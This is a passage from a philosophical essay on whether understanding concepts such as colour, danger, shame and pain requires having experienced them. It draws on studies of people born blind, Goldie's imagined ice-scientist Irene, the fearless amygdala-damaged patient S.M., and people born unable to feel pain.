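Kim, Bedny and two colleagues followed up the animal study in 2021 with 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people. Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* that only half of the blind participants said bananas are yellow. Yet both groups expected two bananas to be the same colour, and they gave similar explanations. Both also thought two stop signs were more likely to match in colour than two cars.

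Bedny's group found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to know arbitrary facts about colour, and were most similar to sighted people when there was a reason for a colour. These results nearly reverse what Bedny described to the National Eye Institute (2021) as a common view going back to Locke, that a blind person can learn arbitrary facts such as the colour of marigolds but misses any deeper understanding of colour.

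Hauptman and colleagues tested this with man-made objects. They asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people to guess how many colours each of 60 objects would have. Having many colours serves a purpose for half of the objects, such as a fairy-tale book, but not for the other half, such as an instruction manual. The blind participants' guesses had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. A separate group had rated how much having many colours would help each object do its job, and these ratings predicted both groups' guesses about equally well. One sighted participant explained a guess about fairy-tale books by saying that the ones at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that the books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

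Blind people also understand that colours come in degrees. In *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, 20 blind and 15 sighted adults rated how natural it sounds to call one object "redder" than another. Both groups found this most natural for two red objects and least natural when the objects had very different colours.

Someone who had only memorised pairs of words, such as "banana" and "yellow", could not have made these judgements about how colours vary and what they are for. Other blind people might do less well than these participants, though. Kim et al. and Hauptman et al. both recruited their blind participants at conventions of the National Federation of the Blind in the United States, and those in the animal study averaged more than 15 years of education.

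The results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to understand a value from descriptions, because values depend on reasons more than the colours of animals do. An act is cruel or shameful because of other things about it that people can describe, such as the suffering it causes or the trust it betrays, whereas knowing that something is a swan doesn't help a person work out that it is white. The scholar who has never felt shame should therefore do better with SHAMEFUL than blind people do with the colours of animals. I expect her to have most trouble where a community's sense of shame is arbitrary, as with a dress code that serves no obvious purpose.

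### Where the brain handles "red"

Brain imaging suggests that blind and sighted people store their knowledge of colour differently. The review *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* discusses a 2020 study by Wang, Bi and colleagues that compared the two groups. Activity in the visual cortex reflected how similar the colours of objects are in sighted people, while activity in language-related regions reflected this similarity in blind people.

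In *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018) scanned people born blind while they thought about words including "red", "rainbow", "rain", "cup" and "justice". Alfonso Caramazza, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that the responses to "red" and "justice" were in the same areas, in a part of the brain that deals with information from language. He added that the question of how alike blind and sighted people's concepts are was far from settled.

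Such scans show that blind people's knowledge of colour takes a different form from sighted people's, but they don't show that blind people understand "red" poorly. Nobody thinks that sighted people fail to understand justice, a value-laden concept, because they can't see it. Finding out how good blind people's knowledge of colour is requires testing what they can do with it.

### Colours and feelings

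Sighted people connect colours with emotions, for example red with anger. These associations are the closest thing to value that researchers have studied in blind people's knowledge of colour. In *Non-visual colour* (2025), Jonauskaite, Gierlinger and colleagues interviewed ten blind people and one person who could see but had no colour vision. All 11 associated colours with emotions and had favourite colours, but only two had been blind from birth. Colour was more abstract for those who had never seen it, and the researchers suggest this may be why it mattered little in their personal lives.

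Larger studies have compared how blind and sighted people associate colours with other sensations. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly. Saysani (2019), in *How the Blind Hear Colour*, asked people to match colour names with musical tones. People born blind chose much the same tones as sighted people, except that they didn't distinguish red from green.

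Sighted people may have learned many of their own colour associations from language. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that people with this condition link colours to emotions in much the same way as people with normal vision, whether they are shown colour words or patches of colour. The researchers suspect that the links come more from language and general knowledge than from what people feel when they look at colours. But these participants could still see some colours. *Exploring touch-colour associations in achromatopsia* (2025) describes M.S., who has no colour vision and was asked to match textures with colours. M.S.'s answers were very similar to those of 17 people with normal colour vision when the choices were colour words, but not when they were colour patches.

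If everyone learns from other people that red goes with anger, then blind and sighted people who know this have both learned a convention. Blind people haven't learned through description something that sighted people know through experience. A person can also know that red stands for anger without having any view about whether anger is ever a fitting response.

### Other senses and other feelings

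Blind people bring a great deal of experience to colour words. From sound and touch they know how qualities blend into one another and vary in strength. Marmor relied on this when explaining to the students what it means for colours to be similar. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind people used gestures less often than sighted people to represent animals and objects that people don't handle, but just as often to represent objects that people do handle. So blind people's success with colour words counts against specific experientialism about colour, but not against general experientialism, since no participant lacked sensory experience altogether.

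People born blind also have a full emotional life. A blind person who learns that red goes with anger has never seen red but has felt anger. The scholar of shame is in the opposite position, because she can observe shameful acts for herself but has to learn about the feeling from others. Studies of blind people's colour associations therefore can't show how well anyone could understand an emotion from descriptions.

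These tests also don't measure whether someone knows what it is like to see red. Mary could rank colour names perfectly before leaving her room. Marmor expected that if the students blind since infancy suddenly gained their sight, they could not point to the colours they had ranked so well. They would be like Marianna with her four slides, seeing the colours without knowing which was which. Philosophers who disagree about whether Mary learns a fact, gains a skill or becomes acquainted with something would disagree in the same way about what these students had lacked.

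The clearest practical loss for people born blind is that they can't apply colour words by sight. To find out whether a shirt is red, they have to ask someone or work it out. The scholar who has never felt shame doesn't obviously have a similar problem with the word "shameful", since she can see what people do and hear why they did it. But she would have it if people recognise shameful acts by feeling shame, as they recognise red things by seeing their colour.

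## Danger without fear: Irene the ice scientist and the patient S.M.

A person who feels fear for the first time learns what fear is like. Goldie (2002), in *Emotions, feelings and intentionality*, argued that she also comes to understand danger in a new way, and he modelled his argument on Jackson's story of Mary. His example, which Blaiklock examines at length, is Irene, an "icy-cool ice-scientist" whose upbringing was so sheltered that she has never been afraid. She knows everything about the dangers of walking on ice. She also knows that people in danger usually feel fear, which makes them try to get away. One day she is out on some ice and feels afraid for the first time.

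If Goldie is right, Irene's story links knowing how an emotion feels to understanding the things that merit it, a link that was missing in the case of the scholar of shame.

### Feeling towards

Goldie was arguing against what he called "add-on theories" of emotion. According to these theories, someone who is afraid of the ice has the thought that it is dangerous, plus a feeling that isn't about anything. On this view, a calm person could have exactly the same thought.

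Goldie replied that emotions involve two kinds of feeling, both of which are about something. A bodily feeling, such as a racing heart, is about the state of one's body, although it can also reveal nearby danger. "Feeling towards" is a special way of thinking about the object of the emotion, which for Irene is the ice. Goldie held that how this thinking feels and what it represents are "inextricably linked". He compared the change in Irene to making out a hidden shape in a drawing. Someone who spots the shape sees the drawing differently, rather than seeing the old drawing with something added.

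In steps, his argument about Irene is roughly this:

1. Before she goes out on the ice, Irene knows that dangerous things merit fear, but she has only a theoretical understanding of fear.
2. On the ice she feels fear, and so gains a new way of thinking about it.
3. To think of something as dangerous is to think of it as meriting fear.
4. Therefore, she also gains a new way of thinking about danger.

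Goldie thought this counted against add-on theories, since they imply that Irene's thought about the ice stays the same and only gains a feeling. He also held that she can now think of the ice "with fear" and imagine from the inside what another frightened person is going through.

Some philosophers would question step 3. Tappolet, for example, connects fear with the fearsome rather than the dangerous. Whether ice is dangerous to someone may depend only on how likely it is to harm them, whatever anyone feels. Blaiklock thinks the difference mostly doesn't matter, because Goldie could restate his argument using FEARSOME. But it does affect what Irene was missing. If danger is only the likelihood of harm, she understood it fully before she was ever afraid, and her fear taught her about a different concept.

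### Learning about danger and thinking about it

Blaiklock's first objection is that Goldie conflates two comparisons. One is between thinking of the ice as dangerous while afraid and thinking of it that way while calm, which concerns using a concept. The other is between how a person thinks of danger before and after she first feels fear, which concerns acquiring an understanding of that concept.

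A mountaineer who has often been frightened can look calmly at a slope and judge it dangerous. She uses the concept without feeling fear, but she already has whatever understanding fear can give. When Goldie writes that Irene can now think of the ice "with fear", he seems to contrast her with someone like this mountaineer, but his story is about someone who has never been afraid.

The philosopher Michael Brady criticised Goldie on the first comparison. He found it hard to see why a thought about danger should represent anything different just because the thinker is feeling fear at the time. Blaiklock agrees but points out, as Daniel Vanello had, that Brady assumed a thinker who has felt fear before, so his criticism doesn't apply to Irene. Experientialists can accept that a calm person and a frightened person have the same thought, provided both have felt fear at some time.

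### Whether fear works like sight

Goldie described Mary's new understanding of red as perceptual, and he seems to have thought of Irene's new understanding of danger in the same way. Blaiklock looks for an ability that would justify the comparison. Mary could already identify red things with laboratory instruments, and after her release she can do it by looking. Similarly, Irene could already identify dangers by reasoning, and perhaps she can now do it by feeling afraid.

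This suggestion faces two difficulties. First, Irene wouldn't be afraid unless she had already seen the ice and heard it crack, so she may seem to learn nothing new from her fear. Blaiklock answers that fear can make the important features of a situation stand out, so that Irene notices the danger more easily. Second, fear is unreliable. People with phobias fear harmless things, and many people stay calm in real danger. So Irene will still have to rely on what she knows about ice, whereas Mary, once she can see colour, will rarely need her instruments.

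Blaiklock accepts that identifying dangers by fear is a new ability and that we can count it as a new understanding of DANGER. But he denies that it transforms the understanding Irene had before. She could already identify dangers, and fear gives her a second, less reliable way to do so.

He also doubts that learning how a thing appears is always important. Harriet, a materials scientist, has read everything about gold but has never seen any, even in a photograph. When someone hands her a sample, she learns what gold looks like. This helps her less than seeing red helps Mary, because plenty of other things look like gold and she will still need to run tests to identify it. Copernicium, an artificial element, is so unstable that nobody has ever seen it, yet we don't seem to understand COPERNICIUM any less fully than GOLD. So even if there were a perceptual understanding of danger, it might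 add little. Dangerous things also don't seem to share a look the way red things do.

Blaiklock's last objection to the comparison is that values are too complex to learn from a single experience, and that people have to earn their understanding of them. Mary can perhaps come to understand red from one look at a rose, but a single fright could hardly teach someone what danger is, because that involves knowing how things go wrong and what it would mean to come to an end.

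This seems true, but it weakens Goldie's position less than it first appears to. Irene already understands a good deal, because she has spent years learning how ice breaks and what happens to people who fall through it. An experientialist only has to claim that a person who has everything else still lacks something without fear, not that fear alone is enough to teach someone about danger.

### Whether the feeling changes the thought

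Another version of Goldie's argument doesn't rely on the comparison to sight. Before Irene felt fear, she knew that the ice merited a feeling called fear and that there was something it was like to have this feeling, but she didn't know what it was like. Now that she does, when she thinks of the ice as dangerous, she can think of it as meriting a feeling she is familiar with.

Blaiklock thinks this improves her understanding, but less than Goldie claims. When someone looking at the well-known duck-rabbit drawing switches from seeing a duck to seeing a rabbit, every part changes, so the duck's bill becomes the rabbit's ears. Nothing like that happens to Irene, who has only filled one gap in her idea of danger.

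Blaiklock then supposes that fear had felt the way shame actually does. Irene's story would be the same, except that she would discover that dangerous things merit that feeling. If a different feeling could so easily replace the usual feeling of fear, Goldie hasn't shown that the feeling and the thought are inseparable, and an add-on theorist could accept everything that happens to Irene.

Goldie might reply that Irene also comes to see more concretely why fear suits dangerous things. This would be the third of the five abilities, seeing why a response is fitting. Goldie says too little about it, though Blaiklock develops a similar idea in his argument for general experientialism, which is about what it is like to value something. Irene may also have already been able to see why fear suits the ice. She knew that fear drives people away from things and that the ice was likely to hurt her,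 and on some accounts of fittingness that is enough.

Danger is therefore a difficult example for experientialists, because we can explain why people should avoid it by citing broken legs and drowning, without mentioning how anyone feels. It would be harder to explain in this way why someone should be ashamed of reading a friend's diary. So the scholar of shame might still have more to learn about the shameful, even if Irene had little to learn about danger.

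### Judging only while feeling

Irene can judge that things are dangerous before she has felt fear. Linda Zagzebski, whose 2003 account Blaiklock also examines, starts instead with a person who can judge that someone is pitiful only while feeling pity for them, and asks how this person learns to make the judgement without the feeling. She wants to explain why value judgements move people to act. Emotions move people, so if value judgements begin as part of emotions, it is less surprising that they move people too.

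On Zagzebski's view, to pity someone is to see them as pitiful, and the seeing can't be separated from the feeling. People make their first, "ground level" judgements while having the emotion. At the next level, they can judge that a person is pitiful without feeling pity. They can later make judgements that use only thin concepts such as GOOD and BAD. She compares the first two levels to two ways of judging colour. A driver may see that a sign is red, or may see only its shape and work out that it must be red because stop signs are.

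Zagzebski holds that even a person who judges without emotion must have a "memory trace" of the emotion. She writes that someone with no such trace "cannot understand the judgment at all". If the same is true of danger, Irene wasn't really judging anything when she called the ice dangerous before she had felt fear. This is a form of specific experientialism, and a much stronger claim than Goldie's, since he allows that Irene had a theoretical understanding of danger even before she felt fear.

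Blaiklock objects that many emotions can't come before an understanding of values, as Zagzebski's view requires. A child who takes offence at a rude remark must already understand something about how people expect to be treated, and about gaining or losing standing among them. He thinks it more plausible that emotions and an understanding of values develop together. He allows that fear may be an exception, since someone could perhaps be afraid without understanding much.

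Zagzebski's account also has a problem that applies to fear. She says that a person can be wrong about what is rude, because people sometimes take offence at remarks that aren't rude. Suppose a child calls a remark rude whenever she feels offended, and doesn't know that she could be offended by a remark that wasn't rude. She is telling us how she feels and not yet judging the remark. To judge it, she needs to understand that her feelings don't always match whether a remark is rude, which Zagzebski thinks people learn only at the second level. Similarly, a toddler who screams at a vacuum cleaner is afraid of it but may not have judged it dangerous.

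### A woman who doesn't feel fear

Irene is imaginary, but a few real people have brains that no longer produce fear in the usual way. The best known is an American woman whom researchers call S.M. Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder, has destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. The amygdala helps to trigger fear. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues describe their attempts to frighten her in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011). She was 44 at the time, and her intelligence, memory and language were normal.

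S.M. had told the researchers for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. When they took her to an exotic pet shop, she went straight to the snakes. She held one for more than three minutes, rubbing its scales and touching its tongue, and never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. An employee told her repeatedly that the larger snakes weren't safe, but she asked 15 times whether she could touch one. She also reached for a tarantula, and someone had to stop her. When the researchers asked why she wanted to touch something she knew was dangerous, she said she was overcome with curiosity. The shop was fairly safe, but the researchers later learned she had behaved in much the same way with a large snake outdoors.

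Researchers also took S.M. to a haunted house at Halloween, with five women she didn't know. She led the way, laughed at the actors dressed as monsters, and frightened one of them by poking it in the head. The other women screamed. S.M. rated her fear at 0 throughout, but said she was excited, as she is on a rollercoaster. In the laboratory, she felt little or no fear while watching ten clips from frightening films, and asked for the title of one film so that she could rent it. Clips chosen to produce disgust, sadness or happiness did produce those emotions in her.

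For three months, S.M. carried a small computer that prompted her at random times to rate how strongly she was feeling each of 50 emotions and moods. She answered 156 times and consistently gave the lowest possible rating to only six of the words: "afraid", "nervous", "scared", "fearful", "guilty" and "ashamed". The word with the highest average rating was "fearless".

Feinstein and colleagues conclude that S.M. can feel every basic emotion except fear. Her ratings for guilt and shame complicate this a little. She may have done nothing to feel guilty about in those three months. But if she rarely feels guilt or shame, she is missing more than one emotion, and we can't be sure that a difference in how she understands danger comes from her lack of fear.

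S.M. lacks fear even though she has been in serious danger several times. Attackers have held her up at knifepoint and gunpoint, and she nearly died in a domestic assault. Police reports support her account of these events. She remembers feeling upset and angry, but not afraid.

### What she knows about fear and danger

S.M. has much of the theoretical understanding that Goldie gave Irene. She told Feinstein and colleagues that most people would probably feel scared by the film clips, and they took this as evidence that her lack of fear isn't just a failure to understand the concept. According to the textbook chapter *Fear, Anxiety, and Stress*, she says that frightened people's hearts pound and that they scream and run away. When researchers asked her to sort emotion words by similarity, she grouped "afraid", "scared", "worried", "terrified" and "alarmed" together.

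She has trouble recognising fear in people's faces, but in conversation she seems to show little that is unusual. *Altered experience of emotion following bilateral amygdala damage* reports that two experienced clinical psychologists interviewed her knowing nothing about her background, and both concluded that she expressed a normal range of emotion. They saw her as a survivor who had coped bravely with a hard life, which is understandable if they assumed she had been afraid.

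In practice, S.M. doesn't act on what she knows. Muggers have robbed her twice in the same parking lot. Feinstein and colleagues report that she has great difficulty noticing approaching threats and learning to avoid dangerous situations, and they think this is partly why her life has been at risk so often. She said she avoided snakes, and may well have believed it, but in the shop she approached them.

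Of the five abilities, S.M. does well at drawing inferences about fear and worst at being moved by danger. She applies the concept DANGEROUS with mixed success. She can apparently recognise that a snake is dangerous when someone has warned her about it, but she is slow to notice threats herself. Nobody seems to have asked her in any detail why fear is a fitting response to danger, so we know little about the ability that matters most to Blaiklock.

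### Panic in people without an amygdala

In *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013) tested whether a threat from inside the body would leave S.M. unmoved, as snakes and haunted houses had. They asked her and two other patients, identical twins known as A.M. and B.G., to inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide. One deep breath of this mixture makes people feel they are suffocating.

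All three women panicked. In *Extreme fear experienced without the amygdala*, Jarrett (2013) describes how S.M. groped for the mask within seconds and cried for help. After the researchers took the mask off, her whole body went rigid, and about half a minute passed before she began to calm down and let go of the experimenter's hand. She later called it the worst feeling she had ever had. The patients panicked again when the researchers repeated the procedure, but they stayed calm when they inhaled ordinary air.

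Only three of 12 healthy people panicked, and those three reported about as much fear as the patients did. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013), many of the healthy participants began to sweat before inhaling the gas, and their hearts beat faster. The three patients showed no fear beforehand.

The researchers attribute the patients' panic to internal carbon dioxide sensors that connect directly to the brainstem and other areas that can produce panic, whereas sights and sounds reach these areas mainly through the amygdala. They suspect that a healthy amygdala may also hold panic back, since the patients panicked more readily than most of the healthy participants, though this evidence comes from only three patients.

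Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues later injected the twins with isoproterenol, a drug that acts like adrenaline and makes the heart race (*Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, 2016). Both became anxious, but only B.G. had a panic attack. She also felt strongly that she was choking and short of breath, while A.M. didn't notice any change in her breathing. Four of 15 healthy women panicked at the same dose.

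The patients told the researchers that the feeling they had on inhaling carbon dioxide was completely new to them, yet they described it as panic. Jarrett asks how they knew what to call it. He suggests that S.M. may understand the concept of fear well, since she talks about fear appropriately. If so, she did better than Marianna, who could see four colours but couldn't tell which was the colour of the sky. S.M. knew from other people that frightened people's hearts pound and that they try to escape, and she could recognise these signs in herself. The researchers' questions may also have helped, if they mentioned fear and panic.

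### Comparing S.M. with Irene

At first sight, S.M. supports Goldie. She can say that a snake is dangerous, but this seems to mean less to her than it does to people who are afraid of snakes. This suggests that she may not fully understand the danger because she doesn't feel the fear.

But S.M.'s brain damage has other effects that could explain her behavior. She is severely impaired in fear conditioning, the process by which people come to fear a signal because something unpleasant has followed it before. Someone who can't learn in this way might go back to the same parking lot however well she understood what could happen there. S.M. also lives in a poor area with a lot of crime, where danger is hard to avoid. Irene's brain is undamaged, and we have no reason to think she was careless before she felt fear. She might have checked the thickness of the ice every time she stepped onto it.

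S.M. had felt fear before the disease destroyed her amygdala. National Geographic's *Meet the woman without fear* reports that she remembers being afraid of the dark as a young child. She also remembers a large Doberman pinning her in a corner, and calls the fear she felt then "gut-wrenching".

If the memories are accurate, S.M. had the experience that Irene lacked, but decades later she still reached for a tarantula. She is closer to the calm mountaineer than to Irene, except that the mountaineer takes care. Her case therefore bears mainly on the first of Blaiklock's two comparisons, between thinking about danger with fear and without it. It suggests that having once felt fear isn't enough to keep a person cautious, and that people may need to remain able to feel it. But that would be a fact about what keeps people safe, which may or may not be part of understanding danger.

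It is also puzzling that S.M. described the panic as new if she had once been so frightened of a dog. She may have forgotten what that fear was like, or panic may feel very different from other kinds of fear. If she had forgotten, then on Zagzebski's view she had lost the memory trace she needed to understand judgements about fearful things. Yet she could still say correctly which films would scare people.

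The panic itself comes closest to what happens to Irene on the ice. Irene learns what fear is like and, at the same time, becomes able to fear dangerous things. S.M. may have undergone only the first change. After inhaling the gas, she knew what intense fear feels like, perhaps for the first time since childhood. But the gas couldn't repair her amygdala, so there is no reason to expect snakes and muggers to frighten her more than before.

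In Goldie's terms, S.M. may have gained a bodily feeling without any feeling towards the dangerous things around her. This isn't certain, because Justin Feinstein said that the patients were "scared for their lives", and a person who fears for her life is afraid of something. Still, her case could help decide between Goldie and Blaiklock. If knowing how fear feels improves a person's understanding of danger, she should have understood danger better after the panic, even if she was no more cautious. If the improvement instead depends on being able to fear particular things, she should have understood it no better.

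The experimenters were studying which parts of the brain produce fear. Neither the University of Iowa nor Jarrett mentions a test of how S.M. understood danger after the panic. A suitable test would have been to ask her, before and after, to judge unfamiliar situations and explain why fear would or wouldn't be a fitting response. Without such a test, we can't tell from her case whether Irene learns anything about danger.

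### Doubts about the case

Some researchers question how fearless S.M. is. National Geographic reports that Elizabeth Phelps, who studies emotion at New York University and has worked with other people with amygdala damage, wasn't convinced by the 2011 findings. These rely heavily on S.M.'s own reports of her feelings, because the researchers didn't measure her heart rate or sweating in the pet shop or the haunted house. *Patient SM*, from *How Emotions Are Made*, raises the question of whether she knew the researchers expected her to be fearless. If she did, she may have behaved as they expected, although this would hardly explain the muggings.

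According to the same page, her brain also shows abnormalities outside the amygdala, including in part of the prefrontal cortex closely connected to it. Some of her behaviour may come from these abnormalities and have little to do with whether she feels fear.

Other patients differ from her. *Fear, Anxiety, and Stress* states that people with amygdala damage report feeling fear normally. Responding to an earlier study with this result, Feinstein and colleagues said that none of its patients had lost the whole amygdala and that most had damage on only one side. That response doesn't cover a 2006 case, cited by Khalsa and colleagues, in which a patient with Urbach-Wiethe disease and damage on both sides began to have panic attacks in everyday life, with palpitations, breathlessness and a fear of dying.

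That patient would be useful to compare with S.M., because someone who has repeated panic attacks knows what fear is like. If this patient were as careless around snakes and muggers as S.M. is, it would be hard to blame that on not knowing how fear feels.

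## People born unable to feel pain

S.M. could remember being afraid as a child, so her case can't show how well people understand a feeling they have never had. People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare genetic disorder, are a better test because they are born unable to feel pain when injured. Scientific American's *MIND on Pain* describes a patient named Smith who hadn't noticed a nail in one foot, and a woman who gave birth without discomfort. People with the disorder can still feel touch, heat, vibration and the position of their bodies. Geoffrey Woods, a geneticist who studied a group of them from northern Pakistan, says they have normal intelligence but "don't know what pain is". As children they get many bruises, cuts and burns, because they have no pain to hold them back.

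One cause is a fault in the gene SCN9A. According to *Understanding the bliss of pain*, published by the British Society for Cell Biology, the nerve cells that detect injury need a working version of this gene to send signals to the brain, so in people with the fault the signals never arrive.

People born unable to feel pain must judge how much a burn hurts someone else, and how urgently that person needs help, without having felt pain themselves. Their grasp of CRUEL may also depend on these judgments, since anyone who thinks burns barely hurt will see little cruelty in burning someone on purpose.

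*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains the logic of such tests using people born without upper limbs. Most people take longer to say whether a pictured hand is a left or right hand when its position would be awkward for their own hand. This suggests they imagine moving their own hand to match it. If the task requires experience of moving one's hands, people born without hands should do worse. If they do just as well, the experience isn't necessary, although they may be doing the task in a different way.

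### Judging how much an injury hurts

In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Danziger, Prkachin and Willer asked people born unable to feel pain and a comparison group to rate painful situations described in words. The patients knew as much about what hurts as the comparison group did, and the two groups were very similar in how readily they inferred pain from faces.

When the groups watched video clips of events that would cause pain but in which nobody showed any sign of it, the patients rated the events as significantly less painful than the comparison group did. Their ratings also varied more, and they found the clips less upsetting.

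The patients may recognize from a description that an accident is painful because it tells them what kind of accident it is, and they have learned from other people that such accidents hurt. With a film, they have to judge how bad the injury is from what they see. People who have felt pain may do this partly by noticing how uncomfortable the film makes them. The patients felt less of that discomfort, which could explain why they underestimated the pain. If so, the patients resemble a blind person who knows a good deal about red but can't tell by looking that a shirt is red.

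This difficulty didn't affect all the patients equally. Their judgements of other people's pain were strongly related to their emotional empathy, which was not the case in the comparison group. Danziger and his co-authors conclude that people don't necessarily need normal experience of pain to perceive and empathise with the pain of others. People without that experience may greatly underestimate others' pain when there are no emotional cues, unless they are empathic enough to make up for it.

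Specific experientialists can't easily accept this conclusion, since they think even the most empathic patient must be missing something. That patient may still lack something that a rating doesn't measure, such as an understanding of why it makes sense to want pain to stop. The link with empathy is only a correlation, and some patients may score highly for empathy because they have learned to take other people's pain seriously.

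Injuries may also be an easy test, because a patient can judge the pain from the visible damage. A migraine causes no visible damage, so a patient would have to judge its severity entirely from what people with migraines say and do.

### Brain responses to other people's pain

Many researchers have thought that we understand someone else's pain by simulating it, using the parts of the brain that produce our own. Danziger tested this idea in 2009 with Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron. They scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 healthy people who were watching videos of injuries to body parts and of faces in pain (Jarrett 2009, *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain*). If the idea is right, the patients' brains should have responded differently from the healthy people's, because the patients had no pain of their own to simulate.

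Two regions associated with pain, the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, responded in both groups. Danziger told Science News in *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine* that his team had expected "a huge difference between the two groups". The researchers suggest that these regions may respond to how distressing a scene is rather than to pain itself. Both are also active when people grieve or are excluded by others.

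The groups did differ in two ways. Healthy people showed more physical arousal when these two regions were more active, but the patients didn't, which suggests that the healthy people's reaction was more bodily. Higher empathy scores also went with more activity in certain regions along the midline of the brain, which help people take another person's perspective, but only among the patients. *Walking a fine line*, an article on empathy in physicians, lists these regions as the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and, when the patients were looking at faces, a region further back in the cingulate. Danziger thinks that the patients have to work out what others feel, a process he calls "far from automatic".

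The scans don't rule out some simulation. Nearby bone interfered with the signal from the amygdala, so the researchers couldn't tell whether that region responded differently in the patients.

A later experiment makes the shared responses harder to interpret. In 2016, Tim Salomons and colleagues applied painful stimuli to the right hands of two people who couldn't feel pain and four who could. Health Imaging reports that the four rated the pain at 3.2 out of 10 on average, while the other two felt none. Yet the two had normal activity throughout the "pain matrix", the brain regions that usually respond to painful stimuli. The researchers told Medical Xpress (2016) that this activity probably reflects other senses, such as touch, which these people still have.

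The experiment included only two such people, so it can't establish what the pain matrix does, but it shows that the matrix can be active in someone who feels no pain. The preserved responses in the 2009 study are therefore not good evidence that the patients shared or understood the pain they saw. The 2006 ratings are better evidence of whether they understood it.

### Reducing healthy people's pain

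Researchers can also test whether people use their own pain to understand other people's by reducing that pain for a while. Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017) did this with hypnosis in *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*. An anaesthesiologist suggested to people lying in a scanner that their right hand was numb, like the hand of a statue wrapped in bandages. They could then stand temperatures 1.3 degrees higher on average before reporting pain. They also looked at photographs of hands, some being cut by a scalpel and others holding one.

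In the 17 people whose results the researchers analysed, the painful photographs normally produced more activity than the painless ones in the anterior insula, the amygdala and other regions. Under hypnosis, this difference disappeared in the regions that respond to pain. But the participants only had to press a button when they saw a left hand. They didn't rate anyone's pain, so we don't know whether they thought the cuts hurt less. Several said afterwards that the task was easier under hypnosis because the pictures disturbed them less.

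Earlier placebo experiments did include ratings. Markus Rütgen and colleagues gave people a fake painkiller and compared them with people who had taken nothing. Those who took the pill reported less pain themselves and gave lower ratings of other people's pain and of how unpleasant they found it. Naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's natural painkillers, removed the effect on both pain and empathy. Another group obtained similar ratings with real painkillers.

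Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, tested whether this effect is specific to one part of the body. They told 45 people that a gel on their right hand was a powerful anaesthetic and that the gel on their left hand did nothing. Neither gel contained an active drug, but the researchers secretly gave the right hand weaker electric shocks so that the anaesthetic would seem to work. The participants then looked at pictures of everyday accidents to other people's hands and at harmless versions of the same scenes. The table shows how much higher they rated painful events than harmless ones, on a scale from 0 to 8.

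| What participants rated | Right hand (fake anaesthetic) | Left hand |
|---|---|---|
| Their own pain from shocks | 3.64 | 5.26 |
| The pain of the person in the picture | 5.42 | 5.38 |
| How unpleasant the picture was to view | 3.80 | 3.67 |

The fake anaesthetic reduced the pain that participants felt in their own right hand, but they didn't think injuries to other people's right hands hurt any less. Hartmann and colleagues had preregistered the opposite prediction. People don't seem to judge how much another person's injured hand hurts by consulting the feeling in their own corresponding hand.

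The gel might still have had a more general effect. Before the experiment, 38 other people had rated the same pictures without gel. They found the painful pictures more unpleasant than the 45 participants did (5.05 compared with 4.08), but the two groups gave similar ratings of how much the injuries hurt. If the gel caused this difference, it affected one of the five abilities, making people less moved by another person's pain, without changing how they applied the concept PAINFUL. The evidence is weak, because Hartmann and colleagues hadn't planned the comparison, and the earlier group had rated more pictures and answered more questions about them.

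All these participants had felt pain before, as the calm mountaineer had felt fear, so the experiments can only show how people use an understanding of pain they already have. The same is true of people who feel pain but have lost other bodily signals. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* argues that intact signals from the body appear essential for effective empathy, but accepts that something else could explain why its participants responded differently to others' pain. "Essential" seems too strong, since people who had never felt normal pain inferred it from faces about as well as anyone else.

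### Pain in limbs one doesn't have

People born without a limb can't have felt an injury to it, though they may have felt pain elsewhere. In *Understanding Otherness* (2011), Aziz-Zadeh, Sheng and colleagues studied a woman born without arms or legs to find out how she uses her brain's representations of her own body to understand what other people do and feel.

*Pain suffering and the self* draws on a review of research about people who have never had a particular body part. When they see someone else injure that part, they are distressed, but only brain regions involved in emotional empathy, such as the anterior insula, respond. The review concludes that they understand the pain by inference, without feeling a faint version of it in their own bodies.

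Someone who has had toothache and earache has a lot of relevant experience to draw on when imagining the pain of a broken toe. These cases therefore count only against an extreme form of specific experientialism, on which a person must have felt pain in the same place as the other person. But they raise the question of how similar an experience has to be. Marco Loggia, a researcher who commented on Danziger's work for Science News, asked how a man can understand menstrual pain and how anyone can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail. If a person must have felt the same kind of pain, most people fail to understand a great many pains. But if any pain is enough, specific experientialists need to explain why a similar feeling that isn't physical pain is not.

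### Feelings that could stand in for pain

People who have never felt physical pain may have felt many of the emotions that usually accompany it. Bruneau (2018) gives the example of a pianist with broken fingers, who may be sad about missing a concert, embarrassed about telling colleagues, and melancholy at the thought of never playing as well again. People often feel these emotions without physical pain, so someone who can't feel pain could know from experience much of what makes a broken finger bad, though not how the break itself feels.

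Danziger's team suggests that the patients may have drawn on experiences such as grief or exclusion when they watched other people being hurt. The encyclopedia article *Congenital insensitivity to pain* mentions a 2019 paper arguing that the condition's name is misleading, because patients might still have forms of pain that don't come from the nerves that detect injury, but be unable to classify them. If so, they would be in Marianna's position, having had an experience without knowing what to call it.

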